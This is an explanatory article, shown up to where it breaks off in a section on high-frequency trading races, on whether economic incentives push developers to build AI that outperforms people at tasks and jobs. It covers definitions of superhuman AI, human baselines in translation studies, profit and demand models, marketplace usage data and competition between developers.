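# Economic incentives to build AI that outperforms people at single tasks and at whole jobs

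## What is the argument from incentives, and what counts as outperforming people?

AI companies earn money by selling systems that do work better, faster or more cheaply than people, and they compete for customers. Forecasters often treat that pressure as a reason to expect machines that exceed human ability, first at single tasks and later at whole jobs. Machines already outperform people at some single tasks. A chess computer beat the world champion in 1997, and businesses now pay for large language models, systems that learn from large amounts of text, to translate documents and write software. Whole jobs are harder to judge, since a company can make a good profit from a system that beats people at only some tasks.

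The plainest published form of the argument is in *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), a wiki page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run prospects of AI. The page was last edited in 2024 and is marked as incomplete. The first seven of its ten numbered steps argue that superhuman AI is physically feasible, and the last three cover the economic incentives to build it.

Step 8 is that such AI could do most human work better or more cheaply, so unless its lead over people were quite small, it should be worth at least as much as the global labour market, where pay totals tens of trillions of dollars a year. In step 9, AI Impacts expects the creators of superhuman AI to capture a substantial part of its value, as the makers of other commercial software do, which gives them a large incentive to build it. Step 10 is the conclusion that if such AI is feasible and there is a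 large incentive to build it, it will probably exist at some point, though the conclusion doesn't include a date.

AI Impacts calls step 9 "relatively uncertain", because building such systems could have social or legal consequences that wipe out the reward. Another reason for doubt is that the page supports its claim about value capture only by comparison with commercial software, and software firms differ enormously in how much of the value they create becomes revenue.

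### What AI Impacts means by superhuman

The conclusion is also more modest than it sounds. AI Impacts defines superhuman AI as a set of systems that together reach human level on virtually all tasks and "substantially surpass human-level performance on some tasks", so matching people is enough on most tasks. A chess engine, a translation system, a medical model and several thousand other products could together meet this definition even if none could do another's work.

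Other definitions set higher or different standards. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Noema's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet that standard and still fail at a fifth of all jobs, which would disqualify it under AI Impacts' definition. A collection of products that equalled people at nearly all work and beat them at a few kinds would satisfy AI Impacts' definition but not the charter's. The Noema article objects that the charter leaves out every human capacity without a market price. That is a fair criticism of a definition of intelligence, but it barely weakens an argument about incentives, since companies have no commercial reason to automate work that nobody pays for.

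The wiki page equates its first condition, human level on virtually all tasks, with "high-level machine intelligence", a term from surveys of AI researchers. But AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) gives the survey definition as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". That is a much higher bar than matching people at nearly every task, so a survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence shouldn't be read as a forecast for the wiki page's first condition.

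The looser definition also affects step 8. Machines that only equalled people, at the same price, would add to the supply of labour but would save an employer nothing on any given task. The savings come from tasks where machines are better or cheaper, and the definition doesn't specify how many of those there are. Grace (2015) of AI Impacts gives a partial answer in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*. She points out that an AI's skills may develop at different rates, so that by the time it has the full set of human skills it will be well past people at many of them, as computers already are at arithmetic. If she is right, development is unlikely to stop at parity across all skills. Uneven development also means that a system can be far ahead of people at some skills for years before it acquires the rest.

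### Narrow and integrative tasks

How far success at one task carries over to others depends on the kind of task. A narrow task, such as choosing a chess move or scheduling jobs in a data centre, is bounded, calls for one main skill and has a clear measure of success. An integrative task, such as running a research project or a department, requires many abilities, coordinated over time. These are the ends of a scale, and most paid work lies between them. Translating one sentence of a contract is close to the narrow end. Translating the whole contract is less narrow, because a term defined in clause 2 must keep its meaning in clause 30. Handling all the foreign-language paperwork of a merger is much more integrative, because it also involves deadlines and arguments over wording.

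Ethan Mollick draws a similar distinction in *Superhuman?*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing. His "artificial focused intelligence" beats an average expert at one clearly defined, demanding task. "Weak AGI" beats an average expert at all the tasks in some jobs, and full AGI beats any human at any task. He thought that systems at the time had probably reached artificial focused intelligence in parts of medicine, law and writing, but he knew of no system that had reached weak AGI.

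*AppSci-Bench* (2026) is a more recent measurement from further along the scale. It had an AI agent build other AI agents for business uses, questioning a simulated client along the way. Two people tried each task under similar conditions, with a soft limit of four hours. The agent trailed the stronger person on most tasks and beat neither person on three, though neither side was consistently ahead. The comparison may understate how well the agent would do against people without AI help, because the people could use a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model the agent used for its scores. It may also overstate the agent's performance, because the agent's score was an average over three successful builds and excluded any failed attempts.

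### Better than whom?

A human baseline is the group of people an evaluator compares a system with. It may be the average person, a trained professional, the best individual or a team, and the choice can determine the result. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported a score in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. A reanalysis described in One Useful Thing put the model in the 69th percentile of all test takers, and in the 48th percentile of those who passed, the group that goes on to practise law.

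Researchers have not agreed on a baseline for human performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, developers who claim an "expert" baseline should state what the experts were expert in and what training they had. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the single reference point with a scale. They grade a question by the share p of the world's population that could answer it, with the level equal to −log_B(p). If the base B is 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1 and one in a hundred at level 2. Unlike a single average, this scale can show that a system is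 ahead of most people but behind the best. The data are its weak point, because nobody has tested the world's population and Romero and colleagues have language models extrapolate from existing samples.

Researchers have argued for years about whether machine translation has reached human parity, and the answer can depend on these choices. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, uses the standard definitions, in which parity means no significant difference between human and machine, and superhuman means the machine is significantly better. He compared one German-to-English system with two human translations of the same news stories. Two professional translators found the machine about equal to the first human version and clearly worse than the second. A third judge, who knew both languages well but was not a translator, preferred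 the machine to both, by 59% to 22% and by 66% to 19%. Three judges are very few, but the same output was rated equal to people, worse than people or superhuman, depending on who judged it and which human translation it was compared with.

The amount of text that judges see also matters. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) re-examined an earlier claim of parity by having professionals rank whole documents, because raters who see one sentence at a time may miss errors that only context reveals. Toral counts it among the studies that refuted the claim. Sentence-by-sentence scoring would be especially unreliable for a contract, where clauses refer to one another.

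Machines have improved a great deal since then. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest in which annotators score human and machine translations together. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the human translation was in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) reexamined expert annotations from earlier contests. The human translation had come first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. Depending on the pair, between 19% and 87% of the segments translated by professionals contained at least one error.

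These results don't settle the case of the contract. The 2025 contest covered material such as news, fiction, speech and social media, which its organisers chose partly so that annotators without specialist knowledge could judge it. In introducing a separate contest on terminology, WMT (2025) describes translation in science, finance and law as "far from being solved". In *TransLaw* (2025), ten certified legal translators rated the official human translations of Hong Kong court judgments above those produced by a system of cooperating AI agents for coherence and style. The language also matters. In *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), human translations of medical texts into Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste, scored 4.43 out of 5, compared with 4.02 for a language model's translations.

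A current system would very likely translate a contract between two major languages better than a bilingual office worker. The evidence somewhat favors a certified legal translator over the machine, but it comes from translations of court judgments by a 2025 system, and newer models may have closed the gap. None of these studies compares a machine with a translator and a reviewing lawyer working together, which is what a careful client would pay for.

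### Better in what respect?

All these comparisons concern quality. A system can also outperform people in speed, cost or reliability, and it may do better on one of these measures and worse on another. *AI agents may be worth the hype but not the resources (yet)* (Briva-Iglesias and Dogru, 2025) tested five machine systems on a 537-word contract and a short news text. A translator might need two hours for the contract, while a language model needs seconds, or at most minutes. Professional raters preferred a single reasoning model in five of six comparisons. A team of AI agents that revised its drafts in rounds came first only once, and it used about fifteen times as much computation, measured in units of text, as a single pass. That makes the team much more expensive than a single pass, but still very cheap compared with a translator.

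AI Impacts distinguishes human-level AI that can match a person at any cost, even ten billion dollars a year, from human-level AI that can do so at a person's price. Grace thinks the expensive kind could arrive years before the affordable kind and should matter much less economically. The affordable kind is the relevant one for an argument about incentives, so a system counts here as human-level at a task if it performs as well as the stated baseline at no greater cost. It is superhuman if it is clearly better than that baseline in quality, speed, cost or reliability, and a claim that a system is superhuman is incomplete without specifying which of these is meant.

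Reliability is the easiest of the four to overlook because average scores hide rare but serious errors. A system could translate ninety-nine contracts better than any lawyer, then drop the word "not" from a liability clause in the hundredth. Whether the client should prefer the system to a lawyer depends on how much that contract was worth.

### Value, incentive and outcome

Discussions of AI often conflate three claims: that superhuman performance would be valuable, that some company would profit by building it, and that someone will build it. Each can be true even if the next is false. Steps 8, 9 and 10 cover them in turn.

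Suppose a system translates contracts perfectly for a few cents. If five rivals offer the same thing, the price falls towards the cost of running the system, and clients keep most of the benefit. The wage bill in step 8 is therefore a poor guide to developers' revenue, since a company that sells a plentiful substitute for labour can seldom charge what the labour used to cost.

Private incentives to build AI can also exceed its value to society, so an incentive to build a system doesn't prove that building it does more good than harm. The economist Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that AI which extends what workers can do creates far more value than AI which imitates them, but that there are "excess incentives" for automation. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes a more extreme case. A client can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for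 $10,000. The client believes that AI lawyers are slowly taking power away from humanity, and cares about this, but hires the AI anyway because one purchase adds so little to the harm. The buyer and seller both gain, while most of the harm falls on other people.

A financial incentive to build something also doesn't guarantee that it will be built. For decades, drug companies have had a strong financial incentive to cure Alzheimer's disease, but they have not managed to. Laws, public opposition or an agreement among competitors might stop a product that would have sold well. *Incentives and Selection*, a post on an AI discussion forum, criticizes writers who make the opposite mistake of showing that AI could do something without asking whether anyone would profit from it.

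Companies sometimes blur the distinction between making money and outperforming people. Keep the Future Human, a policy paper on the race to build general AI, mentions that, according to leaked documents, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. Earning that much would show that customers want the product, but not that it does the work better than people. AI Impacts imagines machines that replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts at a very low price. These machines would outperform people on cost but not on quality, and they could still make their owners rich.

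## When does doing better than people pay more than doing as well?

A company that gives a person's work to an AI system saves the person's pay, minus the price of the system, and may also get better results. It can make that saving as soon as the system matches the worker at a lower price. Better work doesn't increase the saving, so the company has a reason to pay for superhuman quality only if better results are worth more money. How much more they are worth depends on the task.

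### Replacing a worker and improving on one

A system that makes fewer errors than staff saves N × c × (e₁ − e₂) a year, where N is the number of tasks a year, c is the cost of an error, e₁ is the staff's error rate and e₂ is the system's. Two examples with invented numbers show how much this saving can vary. An insurer makes 1 million decisions a year on small claims. Its staff get 5% of them wrong, and each error costs $100. A system with an error rate of 2% would prevent 30,000 errors and save $3 million a year. A restaurant chain takes 1 million table bookings a year. Its staff get 1% of them wrong, and each error costs only $1 because most callers ring again. A system with an error rate of 0.5% would prevent 5,000 errors and save $5,000 a year.

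Suppose that each decision or booking also costs $2 in staff time, while the system does it for 10 cents. Either company would save $1.9 million a year by switching to a system exactly as accurate as its staff. The extra accuracy is worth more than that to the insurer, but it adds only about a quarter of one percent to the restaurant chain's saving. A developer of booking systems therefore has good reason to make them cheaper, but almost none to make them more accurate than a receptionist.

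Buyers may accept a system that makes more errors than people do. A system that got 5% of bookings wrong, five times the staff's error rate, would cost the restaurant chain an extra $40,000 in errors and still save it $1.86 million overall. The insurer has less room for extra errors and would lose money on any system with an error rate above 6.9%. In both cases, replacing staff pays once the saving on wages exceeds the cost of any extra errors, which can happen well below human-level accuracy.

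The gain from accuracy also has an upper limit. The insurer's staff make $5 million worth of errors a year, so even a perfect system couldn't save more than that by being more accurate. A system with a 2% error rate already saves $3 million of that. If the last errors are the hardest to remove, as they often are, the insurer's supplier may eventually stop trying to reduce them.

### Room for improvement above human level

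Some tasks leave little or no room to do better than a person. AI Impacts gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which people can play perfectly, so a machine can't beat a careful player. When people choose lunch from a menu, make a booking or write down a phone number, they already get most of the value available. A machine could still be superhuman at these tasks by doing them much faster or more cheaply, but nobody would pay for superhuman quality.

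Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls this room for improvement "headroom" and gives several reasons a task might have little of it. People may already be close to the best possible performance, as they are at solving a Rubik's cube. They may have already captured most of the value, as fork designers have, so an AI that improved forks twice as fast as people do still couldn't make a fork twice as good. A task can also be too hard for anyone, as long-range weather forecasting may be.

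Grace expects plenty of headroom where slow thinking delays the work, and where people use clumsy methods, such as in mental arithmetic. Contests are another case, because the value of skill depends on the opponent's. A law firm would pay for an AI that argues slightly better than the other side's, and the other side would then want a better one. Grace imagines brilliant virtual prosecutors facing equally brilliant virtual defence lawyers, with the same results in court as before. Buyers in a contest can therefore push performance far above human level without making anyone better off. Her categories are informed guesses, and as far as she knows, it is still an open question how much headroom there is in the domains that matter.

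Better tools for people can also shrink an AI system's advantage over them. Grace points out that an AI system working alone might have made art much faster than a person could in 2015, but hardly faster than a person with an image generator could in late 2022. A buyer pays extra only for an advantage over the best alternative, which is often a person using an older AI system.

### A model of what buyers pay for quality

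The insurer's calculation applies to one buyer and one task, but a developer deciding whether to train a better model needs to know how much total demand would grow. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models this decision for a company that trains a large language model and sells its output by the token, a unit of text roughly the length of a short word.

Each potential buyer has a reservation quality, the lowest quality at which that buyer will pay for the model at all. As quality q rises, it passes more of these thresholds and demand grows. How fast it grows depends on how the thresholds are spread out. Hao and Merrill assume that the density of buyers with threshold q is proportional to 1/q^(1+γ), where the number γ determines how quickly potential buyers thin out at higher levels of quality. Adding up all the buyers whose thresholds the model has passed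 gives

f(q) = (1/γ)(1 − q^(−γ)),

or f(q) = ln q when γ is 0. Demand starts from zero at q = 1. The price per token is p = ωf(q) − δt, where t is the number of tokens sold, ω sets the general level of prices, and δ determines how far the company must cut its price to sell more.

The table gives the increase in f(q) from doubling quality once, and then again, for three values of γ.

| γ | Gain from q = 1 to q = 2 | Gain from q = 2 to q = 4 |
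|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −0.77 | 0.92 | 1.56 |

When γ is 1, f(q) can never exceed 1, so the first doubling brings in half of all the demand there will ever be. When γ is 0, every doubling adds the same amount. When γ is −0.77, the second doubling adds more than the first. Even then, demand grows more slowly than quality does. Going from 2 to 4 adds two units of quality, and each of those units brings in less demand than the single unit from 1 to 2. Demand rises in exact proportion to quality only when γ is −1, and Hao and Merrill's derivation assumes that γ is greater than that. (Their introduction prints the inequality the wrong way round.)

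The company's profit is its revenue minus the cost of training the model and the cost of running it:

profit = pt − 6nd/E − 2nt/E,

where n is the size of the model, d is the amount of training data and E is the amount of computation a dollar buys. Better quality raises revenue twice over, because the company can charge more per token and also sell more tokens. If running costs are small, revenue at the most profitable volume of sales grows with the square of f(q). Even when γ is 1, the second doubling of quality then adds slightly more revenue than the first.

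But each doubling of quality is very expensive. Hao and Merrill assume that quality grows roughly as the 0.3 power of model size and of data. Doubling it therefore requires training a model about ten times as large on about ten times as much data, which takes about a hundred times as much computation. Each token also costs about ten times as much to produce, unless hardware or training methods have improved.

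### Does current spending make sense?

Hao and Merrill use the model to test whether AI companies are increasing their training budgets too fast. They take their growth rates from the research group Epoch AI. Each year, the computation used in training grows fivefold, the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.37, and the efficiency of training methods triples. They derive a ceiling from the model on how fast a profit-maximising company would increase its training spending. The ceiling is 7.59-fold a year when γ is −1 and 4.11-fold when γ is 0, which they treat as a reasonable default. Fivefold growth stays within this ceiling only if γ is about −0.77 or lower, so current growth would make commercial sense only if demand rises almost in proportion to quality.

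The result applies to the growth of training budgets and doesn't show whether their present size is right. It also assumes that companies have as much data as they want. If data run short, a larger model has nothing more to learn from, and cheaper computing only reduces the training bill. Fivefold growth would then be too fast for any value of γ that Hao and Merrill allow.

The figure of −0.77 is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from comparing growth in computation with a ceiling on growth in dollars. Computation gets cheaper every year, so fivefold growth in computation needs only about 3.6-fold growth in spending, which is below the 4.11-fold ceiling for γ = 0. The ceilings are also erratic, since the paper's formula allows only about 1.6-fold growth at γ = −0.1. The calculation still shows that strong demand for quality could justify rapid growth in training, but it doesn't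 measure how strong that demand is.

Hao and Merrill's economic model assumes that the company is a monopolist, so buyers can't switch to a better or cheaper AI model. Competition could change the most profitable level of spending, but they leave that question to future work. They also use a single measure of quality, based on how well the AI model predicts text. Someone who needs a contract translated cares about rare, serious errors, while a programmer may care more about speed, and one number can't represent both. A company might therefore profit from far exceeding human ability in programming but not in translation.

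Hao and Merrill also rule out demand that rises faster than quality. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claimed in 2025 that the value of "linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". They object that the claim isn't well defined and that Altman has an obvious interest in making it, but they accept that someone who expects AI to be exceptionally transformative could choose a value of γ below −1. Their model also omits the possibility that better models speed up the development of their successors, which would give a company a reason to improve quality beyond what customers pay for it.

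The demand function has no term for human-level performance, so a model that passes the ability of a typical worker gains customers at the same smooth rate as before. Human level can affect demand only through buyers' reservation qualities, the lowest quality each buyer will accept. Many employers who now pay people would probably switch to AI at roughly the quality those people provide. Reservation qualities would then cluster around human level, and demand would rise sharply as systems passed it and more slowly afterwards. A developer in such a market would have a strong incentive to reach human level and a weaker one to go far beyond it.

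Other buyers have thresholds well below or above that level. A shopkeeper who can't afford a translator may be happy with a rough translation, while a drug company may want answers that no chemist can give. The incentive to build superhuman systems depends heavily on how many buyers are like the drug company and how much they would pay. Hao and Merrill's curve is based on an assumption about the number of such buyers, which they did not measure.

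### Why a small lead can win most of a market

Hao and Merrill's buyers choose between one model and nothing, but when buyers can compare sellers, a small difference in quality can be worth much more. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained this in 1981 with a theory of why star performers earn so much more than people who are nearly as good. One condition for such large gaps in earnings is that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent. In Rosen's words, "a succession of mediocre singers does not add up to a single outstanding performance". The other is a technology that lets one seller serve a whole market. The Minneapolis Fed's *perfectly competitive superstars* gives the example of the phonograph. Before recordings, a town's best singer might be the best its people would ever hear, but afterwards they could all listen to Enrico Caruso.

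Software is easy to copy too. Suppose two AI systems review contracts. One misses a serious mistake in 2 contracts out of 1,000, the other in 3, and each miss costs the client $10,000 on average. The better system is therefore worth $10 more per contract. If both cost $1 per contract to run, the better system's developer could charge $10 and still win every client who understands the difference, even if its rival charged only $1.

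Small improvements can be worth making for the same reason. Better accuracy was worth only $5,000 a year to the restaurant chain, too little to pay an engineer for long. But if 10,000 similar chains could use the same system, the improvement would be worth $50 million a year in total, and the developer would need to make it only once.

In Rosen's theory, a seller earns more by being better than the next best seller. If the next best option is a person, an AI developer earns more by building a system that outperforms people. Once several systems have passed human level, each developer's reward depends on its system's lead over the others, and human performance no longer affects the price.

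AI only partly meets Rosen's conditions. Another copy of a recording costs almost nothing, but every use of a language model takes computation, and a better model usually takes more of it. If an error in a restaurant booking costs $1, making one fewer error per thousand bookings is worth a tenth of a cent per booking, so even a tiny difference in price would outweigh it. Several mediocre attempts can also sometimes replace one excellent one. If a company can test a program automatically, a cheap model that succeeds on its twentieth try may be as useful as an expensive one that succeeds on its first.

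### Evidence from a marketplace for AI models

Usage data provide some evidence about how much buyers care about quality. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send work to any of more than 300 models. They had records of the model, timing, length and cost of billions of requests, but not the text, so they relied on an automatic classifier that OpenRouter applied to about 0.25% of requests to find out what people used the models for. The price data run from November 2024 to November 2025.

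Across models, price had very little relation to use. A model that cost 10% less got only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $1.96 per million tokens, more than thirteen times as much as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but customers used Sonnet about one and a half times as much as Flash. IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro was cheaper than either, at less than 4 cents, and got very little use.

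The flat relation is better read as evidence that many customers will pay a large premium for quality. Aubakirova and colleagues interpret it as a sign that demand barely responds to price, but that doesn't follow, because they compared different models, and expensive models tend to be better. Customers might care a great deal about price and still pay more for Claude because it does more for them. To measure the response to price, an analyst would need to see what happens when a model's price changes but its quality doesn't.

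The premium has limits. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro cost about $35 per million tokens, and customers used it less than a thousandth as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though GPT-5 Pro was new at the time. Customers also paid relatively high prices per token for work in finance, health and academia, and low prices for translation and legal questions. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that cheap models may already be good enough for these low-priced uses. If so, a developer would earn little by improving everyday translation, even though a merger contract might justify a much better system. The researchers also acknowledge that high prices in technology, the most expensive category, could reflect either the value of the answers or the cost of producing them.

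About 40% of the people who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using the model in their fifth month, a much higher share than among those who started later. *State of AI* suggests this is because the first model to solve a customer's problem tends to keep that customer. This fits the idea of a reservation quality, and it suggests that developers have a strong incentive to cross each threshold first, but that a customer whose problem is solved may not pay much for a better solution. However, the data can't rule out that early users were simply keener than later ones.

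*Demand for LLMs* (2025) also uses OpenRouter data and finds that customers adopt improved models quickly, with demand levelling off within a few weeks. Some new models mainly took customers from existing ones, while others expanded the market. Rosen's theory would predict that a slightly better product takes customers from its rivals, and Hao and Merrill would expect the market to expand when quality passes the thresholds of new buyers.

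OpenRouter's customers are not typical AI users. The data exclude people who use ChatGPT and similar products directly, and overrepresent programming and role-play with fictional characters. People who choose a marketplace with hundreds of models are probably more willing than most to switch models. Aubakirova and colleagues work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, both of which have a commercial interest in the subject. Above all, neither study compares AI with people. Customers were paying more for one model than for another, and we can't tell from that how much they would pay for a model that outperforms a human expert.

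### The Turing Trap

Companies may prefer to build a cheaper copy of a worker even where superhuman quality would be very valuable. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that the incentives for automation are excessive. The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation. In the trap Brynjolfsson describes, workers whom machines can replace lose their bargaining power, and with it the political influence they would need to claim a share of the gains.

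Brynjolfsson thinks three groups are biased towards AI that imitates people. Researchers like to copy human skills because a skill that people already have is clearly possible and probably useful. Managers can replace a person with a machine at one task without reorganising the business, and they can easily measure the result. Labour is also the largest cost in almost every company's budget. Policy-makers add to the bias by taxing wages more than long-term capital gains. In 2021 the top US federal rates were 37% and 20% respectively.

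He adds that imitating people can be harder than doing what they can't. Machines can search billions of web pages but struggle to comfort a baby. To show that imitation alone adds little value, he imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, including herding sheep and repairing carts. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but living standards far below today's, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services.

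If Brynjolfsson is right, companies are under less pressure to build superhuman systems than the value of those systems would suggest. A manager who can save $1.9 million by replacing staff, and can easily test the result, may never look into the less certain gains from doing something new.

One objection is that the same technology can replace one worker's skill and extend another's. Satellite navigation replaced a skill that experienced taxi drivers had spent years learning, and it made newcomers better at the same job. Brynjolfsson himself accepts that most technologies do some of both and that the outcome depends on how people use them. General language models make the two effects even harder to separate, because a developer can sell the same model to one company that wants to cut staff and another that wants to offer a service nobody has offered before.

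The list of jobs also stays fixed in the story of Daedalus. If his machines had automated invention as well, they could have produced new goods. Research is a human job, so automating it counts as imitation, but the results can go beyond anything people have achieved. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, is an early commercial example.

Brynjolfsson supports his claim of excess incentives with thought experiments, tax rates and general observations about business, but he doesn't estimate how much companies invest in each kind of AI. The bias he describes is plausible, but its size is unknown. It is also a bias in what companies aim for, and a system built to imitate a worker may end up outperforming the worker. For example, a booking system designed only to match a receptionist's accuracy could still answer a thousand calls at once.

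## How does competition between developers push ability upwards, and who keeps the gains?

Most buyers can choose between several AI systems, so a developer's sales depend on how its system compares with both rival systems and human workers. An employer may be satisfied with a machine that does a receptionist's job as well as a person, but the developer may keep improving it because a rival could sell something better. Competition can therefore push ability far past human level, as it did for speed in stock trading. It can also push prices so low that developers keep little of the value they create.

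### Contests between developers

An exam with a pass mark rewards everyone who reaches it, so a student who is sure to pass gains nothing by studying more. In a race, the speed a runner needs depends on the other runners. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, treat AI development as a race of this kind. In their model, a developer's payoff is its average chance of beating its rivals in a comparison, minus what it spends. With a single ability, the payoff of developer i is

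u_i = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_j σ(a_i − a_j) − c(x_i),

where N is the number of developers, a_i is the ability that developer i gets by investing x_i, c is the cost of that investment, and the sum runs over the rivals j. The curve σ turns a lead in ability into a probability of winning. A common choice is the logistic curve, σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which gives equal systems a 50% chance each and a system with a lead of one unit a 73% chance. The full model adds up several abilities, such as coding and mathematics, weighted by importance.

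An example with invented costs shows how competition drives ability upwards. Two equal developers can each raise their system's ability by one unit at a cost of 0.1, on a scale where winning every comparison is worth 1. The table gives the first developer's payoff.

| | Rival doesn't invest | Rival invests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer doesn't invest | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Developer invests | 0.63 | 0.40 |

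Each developer does better by investing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore invest, and each ends up with 0.40 instead of the 0.50 it would have had if neither had invested. Their customers get better systems, but neither developer wins more often than before.

Human performance doesn't appear in the formula, which implies that developers still have an incentive to improve their systems after matching people, though Raman and colleagues don't discuss this. Only the gap between developers counts, so if two developers are level, either one gains as much by pulling one unit ahead whether both systems are far above human level or far below it. Treating a human worker as another competitor would change this only for a while. A system five units ahead of the worker already wins more than 99% of those comparisons, so nearly all the wins still available would come from other developers.

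However, no developer can win more than every comparison, which limits how much is worth spending. If winning every customer in a market were worth $40 billion a year, a developer that spent more than that each year would do worse than if it had stayed out. A sensible developer would usually stop well below that limit. When two developers have equal ability, the logistic curve has a slope of one quarter, so a small gain in ability is worth paying for only if it costs less than $10 billion a year per unit.

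Whether developers pass human level before they reach that point depends on the size of the market and the cost of improving their systems. In a small market, or at a task that is very hard for machines, they might stop well below the level of a competent person. Treating the prize as fixed is also a simplification. Better systems can attract buyers who previously bought nothing, as in Hao and Merrill's model, and the prize then grows as all the competitors improve.

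### Crowding at the top

Followers can also catch up in the contest model. If returns to investment diminish, the leader has to spend more and more on each improvement, while a follower can still make cheaper ones. Raman and colleagues prove that the gaps eventually disappear if returns diminish and every follower keeps closing at least a fixed fraction of its gap.

They compared this with ratings from LM Arena, a website where people see answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Their data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, with separate ratings for eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. On the usual rating scale, a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of comparisons between them.

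Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top-ranked model and the tenth shrank by 53%, and the gap between the top-ranked model and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold, so competition did not become closer just because the leading companies each released more models.

Developers improved most where they were furthest behind. In a given category, a developer that trailed the best rival by 10 points more than usual gained about 4.8 points more with its next release. Some of this could be chance, since a model with an unluckily low score tends to be followed by one with a more normal score. Raman and colleagues tested for that and concluded that chance alone didn't explain the result.

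Developers' models still have different strengths, even though competition has become closer. After adjusting for each developer's overall strength, 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category were consistently above or consistently below average in every quarter of the data. Cohere's models, for example, were consistently better at creative writing than the company's overall rating would predict. Google's and Meta's tended to be relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations, and relatively weak in coding and mathematics. These differences grew at first and then shrank, but didn't disappear.

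Competition can lead developers to specialise in different abilities even when all of them are scored the same way. In one of Raman and colleagues' examples, two developers compete in two equally important abilities, and each is four times as productive as the other in one of them. Each ends up investing only in its stronger ability, where it wins two-thirds of comparisons. Overall, each wins half of the comparisons, but a customer who cares about only one ability will clearly prefer the developer that is stronger in it.

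Usage on OpenRouter, the marketplace for AI models, also spread out. Models within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the traffic that the researchers could match to ratings. The effective number of developers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares, grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure equals 4 when four developers have equal shares and is close to 1 when one developer has nearly the whole market.

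The findings fit the contest model but don't prove that competition caused the convergence, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge. Developers could also have converged because they bought similar chips, hired one another's staff and read the same papers. The ratings may exaggerate the convergence, since voters can struggle to tell two strong answers apart, especially on easy questions. LM Arena also compares models only with one another, so a narrow gap at the top doesn't show whether the leading models are better or worse than a human expert.

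### The race for speed in stock trading

Stock trading is a clearer case of competition pushing machines beyond human ability. People on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades in the 1990s and early 2000s, but the major markets are now almost entirely electronic. Computers were already much faster than any human trader when firms began spending heavily to make them faster still.

Suppose a firm has offered to sell shares in a fund at £10.00, and a price change in Chicago makes them worth £10.02. Until the firm cancels its offer, anyone who accepts it makes 2 pence a share. Every trading firm can see the price change and knows what to do, so the profit from this trade, called latency arbitrage, goes to whoever reaches the exchange first.

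Researchers had trouble measuring these races because ordinary market data record only successful orders. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) solved the problem by using a complete record of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The record contained 2.2 billion messages covering the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

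They counted a race when at least two participants tried to take the same offer, or one tried to take it while another tried to cancel it. Some attempts had to succeed and others fail, and the messages had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first, usually within about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

The average company in the FTSE 100, an index of the 100 largest, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than two pairs a day would have come as close together as they did in these races. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. Each company's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22% of its trading by value. Some races were so close that tiny random delays inside the exchange decided the winner, and in about 4% of races the message that arrived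 second won.

Trading firms were paying to be faster than one another, and human speed no longer mattered. A person needs roughly a fifth of a second, or 200,000 microseconds, to react to a signal. The fastest trading systems in the data reacted in 29 microseconds, nearly 7,000 times as fast. A system that took 1,000 microseconds would be about 200 times as fast as a person and would still lose almost every race.

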